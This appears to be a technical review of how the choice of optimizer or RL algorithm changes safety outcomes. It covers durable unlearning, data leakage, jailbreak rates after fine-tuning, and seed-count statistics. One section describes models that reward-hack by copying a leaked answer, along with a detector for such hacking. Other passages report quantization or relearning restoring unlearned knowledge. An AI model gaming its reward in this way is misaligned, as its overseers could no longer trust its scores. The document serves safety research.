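Most work on robust unlearning changes the objective; *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026), for example, covers several objectives but uses AdamW throughout. Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Downgrade to Upgrade*, varied the weight-update rule instead. They ranked rules by how much information each step uses:

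| Kind of rule | Example | Information used |
|---|---|---|
| Second-order | Sophia | The gradient and the curvature of the loss |
| First-order | Adam | The gradient |
| Compressed first-order | signSGD, signAdam | Only whether each parameter should go up or down |
| Zeroth-order | AdaZO | Loss values at slightly shifted weights |

A zeroth-order rule never computes a gradient. It shifts all the weights a small distance $\mu$ in a random direction $u_i$, then the same distance the opposite way, and compares the losses. Averaging over $q$ directions gives the estimate

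$$\hat\nabla f(\theta)=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{f(\theta+\mu u_i)-f(\theta-\mu u_i)}{2\mu}\,u_i$$

If the loss is 2.03 after shifting the weights by 0.01 in a random direction and 1.97 after the opposite shift, the slope in that direction is 3. Testing a few random directions gives little information about billions of parameters, so the gradient estimate is very noisy.

Lang and colleagues found that less informative rules often made unlearning more durable. They explain this for the zeroth-order rule by the fact that its gradient estimate points, on average, along the gradient of a smoothed loss, $f_\mu(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_u[f(\theta+\mu u)]$, which averages the loss over nearby weights. For example, suppose two solutions have zero loss, but one lies in a wide valley with curvature 1 and the other in a narrow valley with curvature 100. Random shifts with a standard deviation of 0.1 raise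 the average loss by 0.005 in the wide valley and by 0.5 in the narrow one. The smoothed loss is therefore lower in the wide valley, where rounding or further training also does less damage. This difference shrinks with the square of the shift size, so it could be negligible if $\mu$ is very small.

For the compressed rules, they argue that compressing updates during training makes the model tolerate compression later. The analogy is loose, because signSGD rounds the update while quantization rounds the weights. A more important factor may be that a sign-based step moves every weight by the full learning rate, even those with tiny gradients, so more weights cross a rounding boundary.

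### Forgetting before and after quantization

The main tests used MUSE, an unlearning benchmark. In its Books version, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the Harry Potter novels must forget them but keep what it learned from a fan wiki. The scores measure, from 0 to 100, how closely the model's text matches the correct text. Each cell gives the scores with NPO before and after quantization to 4 bits.

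| Weight-update rule | Verbatim recall of the novels | Knowledge of the novels | Knowledge to retain |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 99.8 / 85.3 | 59.4 / 36.8 | 66.9 / 50.5 |
| Adam | 0 / 48.5 | 0 / 34.8 | 53.7 / 51.0 |
| signAdam | 0 / 30.7 | 0 / 25.8 | 35.9 / 52.5 |
| signSGD | 0 / 15.6 | 0 / 20.6 | 44.5 / 42.0 |
| Zeroth-order | 20.7 / 16.2 | 23.9 / 16.4 | 36.6 / 21.1 |
| Hybrid | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 54.8 / 38.5 |

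Lang and colleagues label the second number in the last two columns only as the result of an "attack". The attack is probably quantization too, because even the model without unlearning loses knowledge of the novels, and retraining on them should not cause that loss.

With Adam, the model seemed to have forgotten the novels completely, but quantization restored its knowledge of them to nearly the level of the quantized original model. With the zeroth-order rule, the model forgot less of the novels at first and retained less of the knowledge it was meant to keep, but quantization did not restore what it had forgotten. In a related test, Sophia matched Adam before quantization but was the least robust rule afterward.

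The hybrid alternates 20 steps of Adam with 20 zeroth-order steps, ending with zeroth-order steps. The Adam steps produce most of the forgetting, and the zeroth-order steps are meant to make the result more robust. A larger share of Adam steps made the result less robust, while a larger share of zeroth-order steps weakened forgetting. The hybrid and the original model both lost 16 points of retained knowledge under quantization, so quantization alone could explain the hybrid's loss.

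In the News version, where the model must forget BBC articles, the hybrid did less well. With NPO, its verbatim recall stayed near 9 after quantization, while Adam's rose from 0.9 to 34.0. But the hybrid still scored 32.0 on knowledge of the articles, compared with 54.4 for the quantized original. With GradDiff, signSGD ended with slightly more verbatim recall than Adam, and signAdam ended with less than the hybrid, so coarser rules are not always more robust.

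Results were similar for relearning on MUSE. After 100 steps of training on forgotten text, the zeroth-order rule led to the lowest recall among the individual rules, while the sign-based rules only occasionally beat Adam. Lang and colleagues also removed hazardous biology knowledge from another model and then fine-tuned it on 40 of the forgotten samples. The hybrid resisted relearning better than Adam, and with more passes over the samples, the zeroth-order rule resisted it best.

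The hybrid added a modest amount of computing time, taking between 0% and 26% longer than Adam in four MUSE comparisons. Its effect on general ability depended on the unlearning method. In the biology test, the average score on three general benchmarks was lower with the hybrid than with Adam under one method (48.9 versus 53.4) but higher under NPO (35.9 versus 33.1).

### Did the rule cause the difference?

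The runs differed in more than the update rule. Lang and colleagues tuned the retain weight $w$ separately, trying values from 1 to 50 on Books, and because $w$ is part of the objective, two runs in the table may have had different objectives. They searched learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.00001 for Adam but from 0.00001 to 0.00005 for the zeroth-order rule and the hybrid, which also ran for 1,000 steps instead of one pass over the data. As they note, earlier work had found that a higher learning rate alone makes unlearning more robust to quantization. Running Adam with the same $w$, a higher learning rate and more steps would show how much of the advantage comes from the rule. The tables also do not report variation between runs.

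Lang and colleagues offer one piece of evidence that the zeroth-order rule reaches a different kind of solution. They mixed the weights of two trained models in varying proportions and measured how much each mixture had forgotten. Mixtures of the Adam model with either sign-based model all behaved alike, which suggests that the three models lie in one valley of the loss. If so, a separate valley can't explain why the sign-based models were more robust than Adam's. Scores did vary across mixtures of the Adam and zeroth-order models, but they would have varied even without a barrier between the two, because the zeroth-order model had forgotten less to begin with.

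The choice of update rule may matter little before any quantization or relearning. *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* (2025) compared AdamW with SGD on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and measured how much of the unwanted data the model still recalled. AdamW scored 0.39 and SGD 0.42, where lower is better. Adding the paper's own correction to the update direction lowered the scores to 0.17 and 0.20. The test did not measure whether the unlearning would survive quantization or relearning, so it does not show that the choice of rule is unimportant.

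### Different solutions from SGD, Adam and Muon

Weight-update rules can select among solutions with equal loss, just as the algorithm in the background section can select among policies that score equally. Muon, the newest widely used rule, treats each layer's gradient as a matrix. That matrix is a sum of separate patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. SGD moves along each pattern in proportion to its strength, while Muon moves nearly equally along all of them.

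**Theorems.** Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, prove that simplified versions of Adam and Muon reach different solutions even in linear regression. Suppose a model multiplies two inputs by two weights, adds the results, and must output 1 for the input (3, 1). Starting from zero, with step sizes that shrink suitably, the two rules converge to these weights:

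| Rule | Weights | Output for (3, 1) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign descent, a stand-in for Adam | 0.25, 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Muon without momentum | 0.30, 0.10 | 1 | 0.10 |

Sign descent and Muon both fit the training example perfectly, but sign descent relies on the second input 2.5 times as much as Muon does. Gradient descent starting from zero would reach the same weights as Muon here, so this example doesn't distinguish Muon from SGD.

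*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) builds on earlier work to give a theorem on how a network with two linear layers learns patterns of different strengths from very small initial weights. Gradient descent learns the patterns one after another, strongest first, taking time proportional to $1/s$ for a pattern of strength $s$. A simplified version of Muon learns them together, and the learned strength of each after time $t$ is $\min(t^2,s)$. If two patterns have strengths 4 and 1, simplified Muon has fully learned the weaker one at $t=1$, but only a quarter of the stronger one. Gradient descent would learn the stronger pattern in about a quarter of the time it needs for the weaker one.

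Dragutinović and colleagues trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits. Every training image also had one bright pixel whose position revealed the correct answer, a shortcut that fails on ordinary digits. When the pixel and the digit indicated different answers, the final SGD model more often gave the digit's answer, while the Muon model more often gave the pixel's. When the training pixels were dim, SGD reached higher accuracy on digits without a pixel. When they were bright, Muon was more accurate, because the shortcut had become the stronger pattern and SGD learned it first. A developer therefore needs to know how prominent the shortcut is to choose the safer update rule.

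In another task, a network connected seven kinds of input to seven kinds of output but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training. SGD and simplified Muon both fitted those 14 perfectly, but only the SGD network also handled the other 35. These are toy experiments that each took minutes on one graphics processor, and they mostly compare Muon with SGD. SGD is unstable in large language models, and the practical choice there is usually between Muon and Adam.

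### Recovering training data from the weights

The rule can also affect how much a published model reveals about its training data. Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, studied an attacker who knows a classifier's weights and the rule that trained it, but has none of its training images. After very long training with gradient descent, the weights of certain networks approximately satisfy, up to scale,

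$$\theta=\sum_i \lambda_i\,y_i\,\nabla_\theta f(x_i;\theta),\qquad \lambda_i\ge 0$$

where $f$ is the classifier's output, $x_i$ a training image and $y_i$ its label, +1 or −1. The weights are known, so the attacker searches for images that make the equation hold. Only images near the classifier's decision boundary have a $\lambda_i$ above zero, and only such images proved recoverable.

For an idealized Adam, the corresponding condition provably depends only on which weights are largest and on their signs. Under certain regularity conditions, it gives at most one equation for each image near the boundary. With 100 such images of 784 pixels, the attacker has at most 100 equations for 78,500 unknowns. The condition alone therefore can't identify the images, but this doesn't guarantee privacy, because it covers only one family of attacks.

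Habani and colleagues trained small networks on 500 images and scored the 30 best reconstructions for similarity to real training images. They consider a reconstruction recognizable if it scores above 0.4.

| Training images | SGD | Adam | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, two classes | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.43 |
| Photographs, two classes | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.55 |
| Photographs, ten classes | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.53 |

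The "Muon" networks used Muon only for the weights between hidden layers and SGD for the rest.

Habani and colleagues expected Muon to leak more than SGD in practice, even though, by their count, SGD's limiting condition records more about the weights. Their reason was that SGD approaches its limit far more slowly, needing about a million iterations where Muon needed 10,000. They describe this ordering as "a prediction from reachability, not a theorem". If they are right, the gap should narrow when SGD trains for long enough. When both were trained to an equally low loss, the gap did narrow for 100 photographs, to 0.62 for SGD against 0.70 for Muon, but it remained wide for 500, at 0.23 against 0.61. In a network with three hidden layers, the two were almost equal. Adam stayed below 0.2 in all these tests.

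Adam therefore looks best for keeping training images private, but it was among the weaker update rules for making unlearning last. A developer who compares rules on only one safety property could pick one that does poorly on another.

### Safety lost in harmless fine-tuning

Fine-tuning usually makes a model forget some of what it knew, and how much it forgets depends partly on the weight-update rule. Qu and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of Llama 2-7B, which had been pretrained with Adam, on mathematics. Its average score on commonsense tests fell from 63.5 to 56.8 with Adam and to 55.4 with Muon, even though it learned less mathematics with Muon. For a small model pretrained with Muon, fine-tuning with Muon gave better results than fine-tuning with Adam. The best rule for fine-tuning may therefore depend on the rule used in pretraining.

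Fine-tuning can make a model forget its training to refuse harmful requests, even when the new data are harmless. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* that poor settings cause much of this damage. They used AdamW throughout and varied the learning rate, the batch size and the number of gradient accumulation steps. Lower learning rates, larger batches and more accumulation steps all tended to reduce unsafe answers. After training on Dolly, a harmless set of instructions and responses, Llama 2-7B gave unsafe answers to 16.0% of harmful requests with ordinary settings and 4.6% with the best ones.

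They also tried averaging the weights over the course of training:

$$\theta_{\text{avg}}\leftarrow\eta\,\theta_{\text{avg}}+(1-\eta)\,\theta_t$$

The table shows the results of training on Dolly. "Jailbreaks" are harmful requests written to get around a model's refusals. The last column shows performance on harmless prompts from the same collection.

| Model | Settings | Unsafe answers, direct requests | Unsafe answers, jailbreaks | Harmless prompts |
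|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 7 billion | Ordinary | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| | Best tuned | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8% |
| | Averaged | 2.5% | 37.3% | 80.0% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | Ordinary | 63.5% | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| | Best tuned | 13.3% | 66.7% | 80.0% |
| | Averaged | 3.1% | 70.6% | 87.6% |

Tuning the settings made both models safer but worse on harmless prompts, while averaging avoided most of that loss. Jailbreaks still succeeded often in every case, even with the "safe" settings.

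The published formula doesn't explain why averaging helped. The best balance of safety and quality came at $\eta=0.25$. At that value, the original weights make up less than a millionth of the average after ten steps, so the average would be almost identical to the latest weights. The benefit may instead have come from the code pulling the model toward its original weights in some other way.

Kim and colleagues attribute the damage to large movements away from the original weights. When they added random noise to the weights, refusals disappeared while general performance declined only slowly. Unlearning has the opposite problem, because quantization erases small changes to the weights. Unlearning hazardous knowledge with large updates might therefore make the removal more durable but weaken the model's refusals, though neither study tested this.

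It is also unclear how much the safer models learned from the new data. They scored about the same as the ordinary runs on MT-Bench, a test of general instruction following, but a chat model can already follow instructions before fine-tuning. The choice of data mattered even more than the settings. When Kim and colleagues replaced Dolly with a similar number of examples from ORCA, another instruction set, the rate of unsafe answers was zero.

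## How to test whether a safety result survives a change of algorithm

Many comparisons so far have changed several things at once or relied on one run per algorithm. A laboratory testing its own result can do better because it controls the whole training run. Suppose it finds that a model gives harmful answers to at most 10% of test prompts after constrained training with GRPO. Before it trains with another algorithm, it should write down the behavior it will measure, the test prompts, and the largest change it would consider unimportant, such as 5 percentage points.

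### Begin with a problem whose answer is known

Small problems with known answers take almost no compute to run. The earlier example of forecasting artificial events would work, as would the two-action problem from the Safety-Gymnasium section.

The laboratory can run each algorithm from several starting points and see where it converges. A quicker check is to start the policy at the correct answer and average the update over many batches. If that average isn't close to zero, the algorithm tends to move away from the correct answer. The test problem should contain several prompts, some with rare violations or tied rewards, because the effects of normalization often disappear on a single prompt.

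Full-size language models have a partial equivalent. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive the highest reward that any method can reach at a given KL divergence from the starting model $\pi_0$. If $\pi^*$ is the best policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, its gain in reward on a prompt is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[R]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[R]=\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi_0}\!\left(R,\;\frac{e^{R/\beta}}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^{R/\beta}]}\right)$$

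The right side involves only the starting model, so a laboratory can estimate it from sampled responses before any training. Suppose a model answers safely 60% of the time, a safe answer earns a reward of 1, and $\beta=1$. The best policy answers safely 80% of the time, at a KL divergence of about 0.09. A trained model that is 80% safe at a divergence of 2 has moved about 20 times as far as necessary, and the extra movement may have changed behavior that the reward doesn't measure.

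In tests on safety and summarization, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that PPO, GRPO and DPO (direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses) all fell well short of this limit. Best-of-N sampling, which generates $N$ responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, came close to it. The estimate only works for divergences up to $\ln n$, because reweighting $n$ samples can't represent a larger one. With 1,000 samples per prompt, the maximum is about 6.9.

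### Change one component at a time

Replacing PPO with GRPO changes the critic, the normalization and often the way the code averages over tokens. A difference between the two runs therefore doesn't reveal its cause. Smaller changes do, if the reward, data, starting model and codebase stay the same:

| Change | What a difference would point to |
|---|---|
| Leave-one-out baseline to group mean, no division | An error or an unnoticed setting |
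| Group mean to group mean divided by $\sigma$ | Normalization |
| Clipping on to clipping off | Clipping |
| $\lambda_{\text{GAE}}=1$ to 0.95 in PPO | The critic's bias, or its lower variance |

The first row is a control because its two advantages differ only by a constant factor. If the results differ by more than the usual variation between runs, something else in the code has changed.

*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) takes a coarser approach, repeating its observations under GRPO, REINFORCE++ and GSPO. REINFORCE++ normalizes advantages over the whole batch, and GSPO clips whole responses instead of single tokens. All the runs used the same learning rate and no KL penalty. Such a comparison can show that a finding isn't peculiar to GRPO, but if the results had differed under one algorithm, the researchers would have needed to test smaller changes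 to find out why.

How training responses are selected is easy to overlook. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) contrasts its GRPO runs with an earlier study that used KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), which learns from responses labeled good or bad. The earlier study sampled 160 conversations per iteration, one per prompt, and trained on the ten best and ten worst. According to the 2026 paper, this selection lets rare harmful strategies into training, whereas GRPO reinforces only what the model already does consistently.

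The number of samples can't explain such a difference. If a strategy appears in 1% of responses, a set of 160 responses has an 80% chance of including it, whether the set covers 160 prompts or 20 prompts with eight responses each. The difference would have to come from which responses each method keeps and how strongly it weights them. A laboratory could test this by giving both methods the same selected responses.

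### Match the runs in more than one way

Two algorithms rarely learn at the same speed, so the result of a comparison depends on what the laboratory holds equal. Here is an invented example, with reward, KL divergence from the starting model and rate of harm in each cell:

| Updates | Algorithm A | Algorithm B |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 / 2 / 6% | 0.45 / 5 / 4% |
| 200 | 0.80 / 5 / 12% | 0.60 / 8 / 6% |

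B causes half as much harm as A after 200 updates and a third as much at a KL divergence of 5. But both cause harm 6% of the time at a reward of 0.60. B looks safer in the first two comparisons because it has learned less, as GRPO may have done in the experiment by Yao and colleagues.

Equal compute is the right comparison for a developer with a fixed budget. The laboratory still has to decide whether to count updates, sampled responses or processor time, because a critic adds computation without adding responses. The ranking of PPO and GRPO can also change as the batch grows, so the comparison needs more than one batch size.

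Comparing runs at equal reward removes differences in training speed, but it can mislead if a model has learned to exploit the reward. In that case, a second comparison should match the runs on a score that training did not use. Comparing runs at equal distance from the starting model can also miss this exploitation. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, KL divergence rose in much the same way for a model that exploited a loophole and one that didn't.

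The laboratory also needs to set its rule for choosing checkpoints before it sees the results. *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains agents to do machine learning tasks, evaluates every run after 100 updates and never picks a seed or checkpoint by its test score. To match runs by reward, the laboratory could take the first checkpoint in each run that reaches a stated reward on validation prompts.

### Tune each algorithm equally, then compare whole curves

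Giving every algorithm the same settings doesn't ensure that they are equally well tuned. *Exploiting Tree Structure for Credit Assignment in RL Training of LLMs* (2025) searched widely for good PPO settings, then used them as the starting point for GRPO and two other methods. But settings that suit PPO may not suit an algorithm without a critic.

An equal number of trials isn't perfectly fair either, because some algorithms have more settings to tune. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) counts 12 or more interacting settings for PPO and fewer for GRPO. Sixteen trials can cover every combination of four values for two settings, but covering just two values for each of 12 settings would take 4,096. Still, an equal number of trials reflects the limits developers work under. The laboratory should give each algorithm the same number of trials,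 search the same ranges for shared settings, and choose among the trials by one rule that includes safety, using separate validation prompts. It should publish the results of every trial.

Even well-tuned algorithms may settle at different tradeoffs between reward and harm. To compare them, the laboratory trains models with each algorithm at several limits on harm, for example 5%, 10%, 15% and 20%, and plots a curve of reward against measured harm for each algorithm. If one algorithm produces less harm at every reward level that both reach, it offers the better tradeoff over that range. If the curves cross, the better choice depends on how much reward the developer needs. A single point from each curve can't distinguish these cases.

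### How many seeds a comparison needs

A random seed determines such things as the order of the prompts and the sampling of responses, so two runs that differ only in their seeds produce different models. Let $s$ be the standard deviation between seeds and $\delta$ the smallest difference worth detecting. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of runs per algorithm that gives an 80% chance of detecting $\delta$ (80% power) is approximately

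$$n\approx 2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\frac{s^2}{\delta^2}\approx 15.7\,\Big(\frac{s}{\delta}\Big)^2$$

Halving the difference you want to detect quadruples the number of runs you need. With a standard deviation of 5 points, detecting a 10-point difference takes about 4 runs per algorithm, a 5-point difference about 16, and a 2.5-point difference about 63.

The formula treats $s$ as known, which makes it slightly optimistic for small samples. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2019), in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, simulated the power of several tests. These are their results for the ordinary t-test with normally distributed scores:

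| True difference | 3 runs each | 5 runs each | 10 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a standard deviation | 7% | 11% | 18% |
| One standard deviation | 16% | 28% | 56% |
| Two standard deviations | 47% | 79% | 99% |

If scores vary across runs with a standard deviation of 5 points, a laboratory should plan on five or six runs to detect a 10-point difference. With three runs, which is common in language-model papers, it would miss the difference more than half the time.

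Missing a real difference matters here because the laboratory hopes to show that its result survives. Even if four runs of each algorithm give the same average harm, the 95% interval for the difference extends 8.7 points in each direction, so the second algorithm could be much worse. The laboratory can claim that the change makes no important difference only if the whole interval fits inside the margin chosen at the start. With a margin of 5 points and no true difference, a standard equivalence test needs about 18 runs per algorithm for 80% power.

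The standard deviation has to come from a pilot study, and small pilots tend to underestimate it. *How Many Random Seeds?* (Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer, 2018) gives an example where an estimate 40% too low leads a researcher to plan 7 runs when 17 are necessary. It recommends 20 pilot runs, which few laboratories could afford with a large model. A cheaper safeguard is to plan with the upper 80% confidence limit for the standard deviation. After five pilot runs, this limit is 1.56 times the measured value, which multiplies the planned number of runs by 2.4.

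False alarms are also common. The same tutorial compares two sets of five runs and finds a significant difference, with a p-value of 0.031, although both sets came from the same algorithm and code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017) split ten identical TRPO runs into two groups of five and got a p-value of 0.0016, but there are 126 ways to make such a split, so it isn't hard to find one with a low p-value. Testing several pairs of algorithms raises the risk further. Four algorithms form six pairs, and correcting for six tests raises the number of runs needed in the example above from 16 to about 24.

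### Which intervals to use, and what to measure

For a single safety score, Colas and colleagues recommend Welch's t-test, which doesn't assume that the two algorithms' scores vary equally. With fewer than 50 runs, they advise against the bootstrap, which resamples the observed runs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes advice from Agarwal and colleagues (2021) to use a bootstrap with only a few runs per task. This version resamples within each task and combines many tasks, so it draws on many more scores. It suits a benchmark with dozens of environments better than it suits a single measured rate of harm.

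Agarwal and colleagues also propose the interquartile mean, which drops the best and worst quarters of the scores before averaging. This makes sense for task performance, but for safety it could discard the runs a developer needs to know about. A laboratory should at least report the worst run alongside the mean.

The spread between seeds depends heavily on the behavior, as three studies with three seeds each show:

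| Study | Steady measure | Less steady measure |
|---|---|---|
| *QLPO* (2026), 7 billion parameters, GRPO | Accuracy: 68.7% ± 0.5 | Length: 9,256 ± 1,076 tokens |
| *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), 32 billion | Share of problems solved: ± 0.2 to 0.5 points | Rates of particular failures: ± 1.3 to 3.3 points |
| *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), 35 billion | Reasoning in Greek: 100% every time | Missing answer line: 3% to 41% |

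Using the standard deviation of accuracy to plan a safety test could therefore make the number of runs badly wrong. By the formula, detecting a 2-point difference takes one run per algorithm if the standard deviation is 0.5 points and 43 if it is 3.3.

Direct measurements of safety also vary between runs. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), five versions of a small Llama model were fine-tuned on the same data with the same settings, and in the most extreme case their harmfulness scores ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. That range suggests a standard deviation of about 0.04. Large effects can still be detected despite this variation. *DACE* (2026) compares two safety training methods over three seeds and finds that its main safety gains are at least ten times the spread across seeds. It treats smaller differences in answering harmless requests as noise.

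Repeating only the last stage of training misses the variation that comes from pretraining. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied 75 small models, from three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets. They gave each model the same safety training twice, with the data in a different order each time. The pretraining dataset explained 49% of the variance in how often the final models failed to refuse jailbreak prompts, the pretraining run explained 32%, and the order of the safety data explained 19%. For a fixed pretraining dataset, varying both the pretraining run and the order of the safety data gives a standard deviation about 1.6 times as large as varying the order alone.

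If several starting models are available, the laboratory should train each one with both algorithms and compare the two results for each starting model, so that differences between starting models largely cancel. It should also search for jailbreaks separately in every trained model. Chang and colleagues found that the best of 91 attack templates for one model was still the best in 67% of comparisons when the safety-training seed changed, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. They did not vary the algorithm, so how well attacks carry over between algorithms is unknown.

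### Repeating one result with GRPO

*Is It Thinking or Cheating?* gives a direct example of such a test. It proposes TRACE, a method for detecting reward hacking that a model's written reasoning doesn't reveal. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer at each, plots the average reward, and uses the area under the curve as its score. A model that copies a leaked answer can earn the reward almost immediately, while one that solves the problem needs most of its reasoning.

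Most of the runs used RLOO. The researchers repeated the test with GRPO on a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the score again rose once the model began to exploit the loophole. But the scores of models trained without a loophole stayed flat under RLOO and fell under GRPO.

This supports the claim that the detector works under both algorithms, at least for one model. It doesn't show that the algorithms cause equal amounts of hacking, because the researchers trained each hacking model until it earned more reward than its counterpart trained without a loophole. TRACE raises an alarm when a score exceeds the model's average before training, so the falling scores of models that aren't hacking could make false alarms rarer under GRPO than under RLOO.

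### Six objectives with the optimizer fixed

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, ran the reverse experiment. They kept the learning rate, batch size and number of training tokens the same and varied the fine-tuning objective:

- Supervised fine-tuning, which imitates example answers
- DPO
- ORPO (odds ratio preference optimization), which adds a preference term to the supervised loss
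- Supervised fine-tuning with a KL penalty
- Conditional fine-tuning, which marks text as safe or unsafe with special tokens
- Inoculation prompting, which adds explicit requests for bad behavior to half of the training prompts so that the model won't learn to behave that way unprompted

Researchers trained models with different objectives on harmless tasks, such as school mathematics, and then tried to jailbreak the models. With up to 50,000 training tokens, attack success rates were similar across objectives. From 200,000 tokens the rates diverged, rising fastest with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. At 800,000 tokens, attacks on a Llama model succeeded 8.7% of the time with ORPO and 9.3% with inoculation prompting. ORPO looks slightly safer, but its accuracy was 60.0%, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting, so these results alone don't show which method offers the better tradeoff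 between safety and accuracy.

The pattern is less clear in the averages over all training lengths and attacks. On the mathematics task, supervised fine-tuning had the second-lowest rate, at 8.5%, and the KL penalty had the highest, at 11.5%. On the other three tasks, the six averages differed by at most 1.6 points, which is within their margins of error.

The design rules out different learning rates as a cause, but one shared learning rate may suit some objectives better than others. The training signal also differed in more than the loss, because Vennemeyer and colleagues gave DPO and ORPO unsafe responses to reject but gave supervised fine-tuning none. Since they didn't vary the reinforcement learning algorithm, their results can't show how much it matters compared with the objective.

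### Four methods that differ in everything

*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2025; presented at an EACL 2026 workshop) compared PPO, DPO, ORPO and KTO. The researchers used each method to train an instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a mixture of ordinary and safety data. The table shows how often each resulting model answered harmful requests it should have refused, as judged by a larger Llama model. Only the first of the three test sets resembles the training data.

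| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF | BeaverTails | DataAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best of 16 samples | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |

These large differences are useful to someone choosing among complete training recipes, but they don't show what caused them. The four methods have different losses, and only PPO uses a separate reward model and trains on newly generated responses. PPO's learning rate was ten times that of DPO and KTO. Janiak and colleagues also adjusted PPO's KL penalty to keep the divergence below 6, because higher divergence led to many needless refusals on the evaluation set. They report no similar adjustment for the other methods.

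PPO might have been safer than best-of-16 sampling simply because it moved further from the starting model. Choosing the best of 16 samples produces a divergence of at most $\ln 16-15/16\approx1.8$, well below what PPO's limit allowed. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of PPO's training, even though best-of-16 sampling used the same reward model and left the starting model's weights unchanged.

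DPO did best and ORPO worst among the four trained methods in Janiak and colleagues' study, while Vennemeyer and colleagues found ORPO more robust than DPO after long training. The two studies started from different models, and Janiak and colleagues tried to make a model safer, while Vennemeyer and colleagues measured how much safety a model lost while learning something else. A ranking of methods from one setting is therefore weak evidence about the ranking in the other.

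### Cheaper substitutes for full retraining

Using a larger test set is usually the easiest improvement. If a model gives harmful answers half the time, a test with 100 independent prompts has a standard error of 5 points, so apparent variation between seeds could come entirely from sampling error in the test. With 1,600 prompts, the standard error is 1.25 points. *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) reports that three nearly identical RLOO runs differed by up to 2 points on average, and attributes most of the larger variation on individual benchmarks to the benchmarks' small size.

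To estimate noise, *SHARD* (2026) resampled each trained model's answers five times per prompt because retraining every model was too expensive, but it acknowledges that this doesn't replace repeated training. A laboratory can at least train its original setup a second time. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* recommends doing this before any other experiment, after finding that accuracy varied by 7.7 points across three seeds, which was more than the effect of any change it tested to the data or training recipe.

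Some checks don't require a full new training run. The laboratory can save a few batches of scored responses and calculate the update each algorithm would make from them. This would reveal, for example, that a multiplier has no effect on groups with equal rewards. The laboratory can also copy a run partway through and continue each copy with a different clipping rule, as Park and colleagues did. These methods detect immediate effects but not those that build up over hundreds of updates.

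Smaller models allow complete runs with many seeds, but the ranking may change with size, as Yao and colleagues found for GRPO and DAPO. A laboratory that relies on small models should test at least three sizes and confirm the trend with a few runs at full size.

### What a failed test would imply

If the result changes with the algorithm, the pattern of the failure suggests what to do next:

| Pattern | Likely explanation | Next step |
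|---|---|---|
| The algorithms rest at different points on the small problem | One of them favors a different policy | Remove normalization or the critic and repeat |
| Harm differs at equal compute but not at equal reward | One learns faster | Train the slower one longer |
| Reward and measured cost agree, but another harmful behavior differs | The objective doesn't cover that behavior | Add a cost for it |
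| One reward–cost curve is better throughout | The algorithm affects the tradeoff itself | Change one component at a time to find the cause |
| The interval includes both zero and an important difference | Too little data | Add seeds or test prompts |

A failed test undermines the inference that another model will be equally safe because it had the same reward, cost and limit. The laboratory would then need to measure safety again whenever it changed the algorithm, even if the objective stayed the same. The original measurement still holds for the original model. If a model trained with GRPO gave harmful answers to 8% of prompts, a different result with PPO doesn't change that figure.

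## Whether safety claims should name the algorithm

A developer can claim that a particular trained model is safe, or that a training method makes models safe. Anyone with access to the model can test the first claim without knowing how the developer trained it. The second is a prediction about models that don't exist yet, so it depends on the whole setup in which the developer tested the method, including the optimization algorithm. A developer therefore needs to identify the algorithm only when making the second claim, and its name alone is rarely enough.

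### Testing a finished model

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, end their training procedure, HC-RLHF, with a test of the first kind. The trained model answers prompts that training did not use, and a learned cost model scores each answer for harm. The procedure releases the model only if an upper bound on its average cost is within the limit. For $m$ answers with average cost $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s_C$, the bound is

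$$U=\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s_C}{\sqrt m}$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted chance of releasing a model that exceeds the limit, and $t$ comes from Student's t distribution. Suppose the limit is 0, $\delta$ is 0.1, and the costs of 4,000 answers have a standard deviation of 3. The second term is then about 0.06, so a model with an average cost of −0.10 passes and one with −0.05 fails.

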